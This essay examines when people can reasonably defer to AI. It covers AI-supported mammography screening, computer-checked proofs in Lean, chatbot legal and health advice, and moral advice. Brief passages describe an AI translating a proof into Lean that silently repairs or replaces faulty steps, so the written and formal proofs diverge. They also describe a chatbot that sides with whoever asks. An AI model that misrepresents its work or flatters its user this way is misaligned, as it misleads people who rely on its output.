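People ask the same few chatbots about many subjects, but the ways of checking the answers differ greatly from one subject to another. A breast-screening programme can wait two years and count the cancers it missed. A computer program can check a mathematical proof step by step. Someone who asks a factual question, such as how much notice her employer must give her, can sometimes look up the statute. Nobody can look up how often an adviser has been right about a moral question, such as what people owe their parents.

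### Breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could make the second radiologist unnecessary for most women. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

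Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then compared interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. I calculated the approximate counts in the first two rows below from these rates, with about 53,000 women in each group. The percentages are the trial's own, as the position paper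 and epocrates report them.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 339 | 265 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that reading with AI was not meaningfully worse, and they succeeded. AusDoc's headline claims more than that, but if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of 11 or more interval cancers about 40% of the time.

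Screening with AI found about 74 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed over the next two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have surfaced after that, or never. The position paper counts them as a real benefit because most were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, though longer follow-up is needed to show whether finding them early saves lives.

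A woman in such a programme defers to the whole arrangement of AI and radiologists, and the trial gives her very good grounds to do so. It compared that arrangement with standard practice on women like her, and checked the results partly against what later happened to them. The trial gives her no such grounds to defer to the AI alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* suggests that the system might miss cancers without a radiologist. In Norwegian records, version 1.7 of the system, the one used in MASAI, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. A programme that let the system clear every woman with a lower score would have missed the other 12.9%, or about one in eight.

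MASAI is less help to a radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow on a mammogram that the system scored 2. The trial compared whole groups, so its totals do not show who tended to be right when the radiologist and the system disagreed. The Norwegian figures give her a reason to stand by her judgment, since human readers had caught all of those low-scoring cancers. She is also the only person who will look at the image. Lange thought validated imaging systems came close to meeting his conditions for authority, and MASAI supports him on the narrow question of whether a mammogram needs a second reader.

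A new version of the software would weaken these grounds. Version 2.1 gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, where version 1.7 did about the same (45.0%). The new version may well be better overall, but MASAI did not test it. Changing which mammograms score 10 also changes which ones a second radiologist reads. Before adopting a new version, a programme can run old mammograms through it, as the Norwegian researchers did, and then keep counting interval cancers. It should also watch for loss of skill, since its radiologists will get much less practice. Gommers also drew a limited conclusion, telling reporters that the results "potentially justify" using AI to relieve radiologists' workloads, according to AJMC (2026).

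### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematicians usually can't test an AI's claim against a later outcome, but they can ask for a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a program that is tiny compared with many of the proofs it checks, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The check is the same whether the proof was written by a professor or by a model that often guesses. A mathematician can therefore use an AI's theorem by relying on the kernel instead of the AI, though she also has to rely on whoever confirmed that the Lean statement matches the theorem as announced.

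The kernel can be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check that let the kernel accept a contradiction. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

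The false proof had also passed nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently. Nanoda had the check that Lean lacked, but an unrelated bug in a week-old version let the proof through. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. If lean4lean had accepted the proof too, that would have been no further evidence that the step was sound.

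Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can run a proof through all of them with one command. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote one of these kernels and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, so users still have to trust it to some extent. But a false proof would now usually have to exploit separate bugs in several programs.

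People also have to check the statement. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The obvious two-line version in Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can be proved and the proof looks like a success.

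In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code and estimates that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. A reader who accepted such a paper's main theorem because they saw "checked in Lean" would still be trusting the AI, since Lean had not checked that theorem.

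The quantum Yang–Mills proof shows how much work it can take to check a theorem's statement. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and OpenAI's models proved that a quantum version of it exists mathematically in four dimensions. Five outside experts reviewed the result. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, were checking whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By November 25 they had concluded that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

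Someone who knows no quantum field theory now has good grounds to believe the result, because the kernel has checked the steps and five named specialists vouch for the meaning. The specialists' approval is credible because they were evidently willing to withhold it. They found a fault in the test OpenAI proposed, and they said publicly that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. The grounds for belief would disappear if another expert found an error in one of the definitions. Those grounds do not extend to the other OpenAI material that the committee released the same day and marked as unassessed.

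A Lean check also does not establish that the written proof people read is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, and found that the two arguments do not correspond. An AI translating a written proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it can repair or replace a faulty step along the way. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem. This result covers all possible texts, so a specialist may still be able to compare one paper with its code. It also does not cast doubt on a theorem whose formal statement is right. But a student who learns the subject from the written proof is deferring to the AI rather than relying on the Lean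 check.

### Is a true theorem enough?

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. Their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can solve major problems but calls solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution used to be a reliable sign of new insight because people could hardly find one without it. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the ideas until students could learn them. AI can now produce the solution before any human has the insight.

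In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that understanding is what matters, but argues that the standard for understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs, and the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He likewise expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs.

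The two sides disagree more about what happens after people accept a result than about deference itself. A physicist who only needs to know that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists can take the result on trust. A mathematician who wants to know *why* it exists gains little until somebody digests the written proof, which is 1,147 pages long according to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. OpenAI itself describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The medallists worry that few people will digest the proofs if new theorems keep arriving faster than anyone can study them.

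Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that many AI systems leave nobody who can answer for their results, because no human can follow how the systems reach them. Scientists cannot redo all their colleagues' work, so on a widely held view they have to trust one another. This trust is more than the reliance a climber places on a rope, because a colleague who invents data betrays the people who trusted her. Only someone who can take responsibility can be trusted in this sense. Scientists may therefore use an instrument they don't understand, provided that a trustworthy person understands it and answers for it.

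Lean partly solves this problem. Nobody has to follow how OpenAI's models found the Yang–Mills proof, because Lean's kernel checks the finished proof. People understand the kernel, and they answered for it publicly when it failed. Koskinen's argument is stronger for the roughly 55% of OpenAI's papers that came without Lean code. According to Xena, three of those papers were retracted by mid-November because of a sign error.

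The argument also applies to things no kernel checks, such as attribution. Scientists trust their colleagues not to take credit for other people's ideas, and a proof compiles whether or not it credits anyone. The committee found OpenAI's submission inadequate in this respect.

Mammography is a harder case for Koskinen, because researchers can count the cancers the system missed without knowing how it scores an image. She could reply that women still have to trust the people who ran the trial and the people who would stop using the system if interval cancers rose. That seems right, but then the accountable people need to understand only how well the system performs, not how it works inside.

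### Everyday questions about law and health

Suppose a cleaner in Bogotá hurts her back and asks a chatbot whether her employer can dismiss her while she is on sick leave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* gives her some direct evidence about its reliability. The best model tested was right 90.5% of the time, which is probably far better than she would do alone.

But a real dispute usually raises several questions, such as whether her contract counts as employment, whether the injury happened at work, and how long she has to complain. If there are five questions, and the chatbot has a 90.5% chance of getting each one right independently of the others, it will get all five right only 61% of the time.

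She would learn little from other users' experience, because people discover only some of a chatbot's mistakes. Suppose 100 workers ask whether they have a claim against their employer, and 50 of them do. A bold chatbot tells 45 of those 50 that they have a claim, and wrongly tells 5 of the other 50 the same. All 50 workers it encourages go to court and 45 win, so it seems to be right 90% of the time. A timid chatbot encourages only the 30 workers with the strongest claims. All 30 win, so it seems perfect, but it has wrongly put off 20 people who would have won. They never find out, because they never go to court. The timid chatbot's true accuracy is 80%, compared with 90% for the bold one.

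Medical advice has the same gap. If a chatbot tells the patient with the numb hand that she can safely wait, and the nerve slowly gets worse, she may attribute the damage to age.

Sources can make up for some of this. If the chatbot cites an article of the labour code, the cleaner can look it up. If the article does not exist, she should stop relying on the answer. If it exists and plainly forbids such dismissals, she no longer has to take that on trust, though she would still be deferring to the chatbot on whether a later ruling had created an exception. Suppose that opening the source exposes 6 of the 9.5 wrong answers in every 100 and casts no doubt on the right ones. An answer that survives the check is then about 96% likely to be right. She benefits only if she opens the link, which very few people do.

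A general chatbot has no single validated domain, so Lange's condition about domain mismatch applies to many of the questions people ask it. The cleaner can reasonably rely on it to learn that the law may protect sick workers, what that protection is called, and which office takes complaints, because a mistake would waste an afternoon. Before she signs a resignation letter, she should ask a union or a legal-aid lawyer, since she may not be able to withdraw it. A second chatbot is a poor substitute because it may well repeat the first one's mistake. If she cannot reach a person, the chatbot's answer is still better than her own guess, especially if the model has a low guessing rate.

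### Moral and personal advice

Suppose the patient with the numb hand drives a school bus. If she tells her employer about the numbness, she may lose several weeks' pay. She asks a chatbot whether she has to tell, and it answers that she does.

Much of this advice may rest on facts, such as how often the condition weakens a driver's grip and what the licensing rules require. Deferring to the chatbot about these is no different from deferring to it about her median nerve. Philosophers worry about what Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), calls pure moral deference. In such a case, the driver already knows all the relevant facts but takes the chatbot's word for how much risk to the children she may accept for the sake of her wages. Many people find this odd, though they readily defer about nerves and statutes. McGrath asks why it should seem odd if moral questions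 have true answers, as other questions do.

McGrath's later work develops one explanation, that we have no independent way to find out who is reliable about morality. We can check a weather forecast against the weather, but we can check a moral adviser's verdicts only against other moral opinions, usually our own. A tester could ask a chatbot 5,000 moral questions, but the answer key would have to come from somebody's judgements. A high score would show that the chatbot agrees with those people, and the driver would then need a reason to trust them.

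Testers can still find evidence against a moral adviser, for example by presenting the same case from the driver's side and then from the side of a parent whose child rides the bus. If the chatbot tells the driver that she may keep quiet and tells the parent that the driver must speak up, at least one answer is wrong, and the chatbot is probably siding with whoever asks. Passing the test would be much weaker evidence that the advice is right, since an adviser can be consistently wrong.

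Alison Hills gives another explanation in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor believes that eating meat is wrong, but only because a reliable friend told her so. Hills accepts that Eleanor may know this, but thinks she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why something is wrong and to reach the right conclusion in similar cases. Without that understanding, she cannot do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, or justify herself to other people. On this view, deferring to an adviser with a perfect track record would have the same problem.

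We could separate the two explanations if we somehow learned that the chatbot was right about 95% of such questions and the driver about 70%, because the evidence would no longer be missing. The philosopher David Enoch argues that in such a case a person should defer, because other people bear the risk of her mistakes. If the driver tries to work out her duty for herself and gets it wrong, the children on the bus gain nothing from her efforts. This is a strong reply to the view that the value of understanding justifies acting on worse judgement. Understanding still has value, though, because a driver who doesn't know why she had to report her hand may not see that she should also report a new medicine that makes her drowsy.

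The main obstacle to deferring to today's chatbots on purely moral questions is therefore missing evidence, since nobody has the record that Enoch's argument requires. Hills's point explains why we would still lose something by deferring even if we had that record.

People do not seem to look mainly for verdicts they already agree with. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. In one example, a parent has to choose between a promotion and more time with the children. For a participant who put family first, the three AI advisers would reply roughly as follows:

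| Adviser | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the decision and the reason | Keep the family time | Being present is how you care for your children |
| Shares only the decision | Keep the family time | You stay free for a bigger offer later |
| Shares only the reason | Take the promotion | The extra money will provide for your children |

In 40% of choices, participants said they would consult the adviser who shared only their reasons. This was 8.3 percentage points higher than for the adviser who shared both their reasons and their decision, and 10.1 points higher than for the one who shared only their decision. The preference was statistically clear but not large, since choosing at random would give each adviser about 33%.

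The preference weakened when participants considered the same advisers for new, hypothetical tasks, where no adviser was consistently the favourite. Participants rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about which one to consult, and in 38% of choices about which one to let act on their behalf.

The experiment measured whom people want to ask, not whether they believed the answers. Park and colleagues also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have favoured the option classed as contrary to their values. Still, the result fits the idea that people who ask for moral advice often want considerations they can weigh for themselves. An adviser that starts from someone's own values and reaches a different conclusion from theirs may show them something they have missed.

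This use of a chatbot does not require a track record. If its reply raises the question of whether a colleague could take over the bus driver's route for a month, she can see at once that the question matters. But she should not treat a persuasive case as evidence that its conclusion is right. For every dilemma, Park and colleagues generated four confident replies, defending each decision on the basis of each of the two competing values, and tested them on people to make sure that the reasoning was clear. A chatbot can generate an argument from the driver's concern for the children that she should report her hand, and another from the same concern that they are safer with a driver who knows them. She learns more by asking for both arguments and judging them herself.
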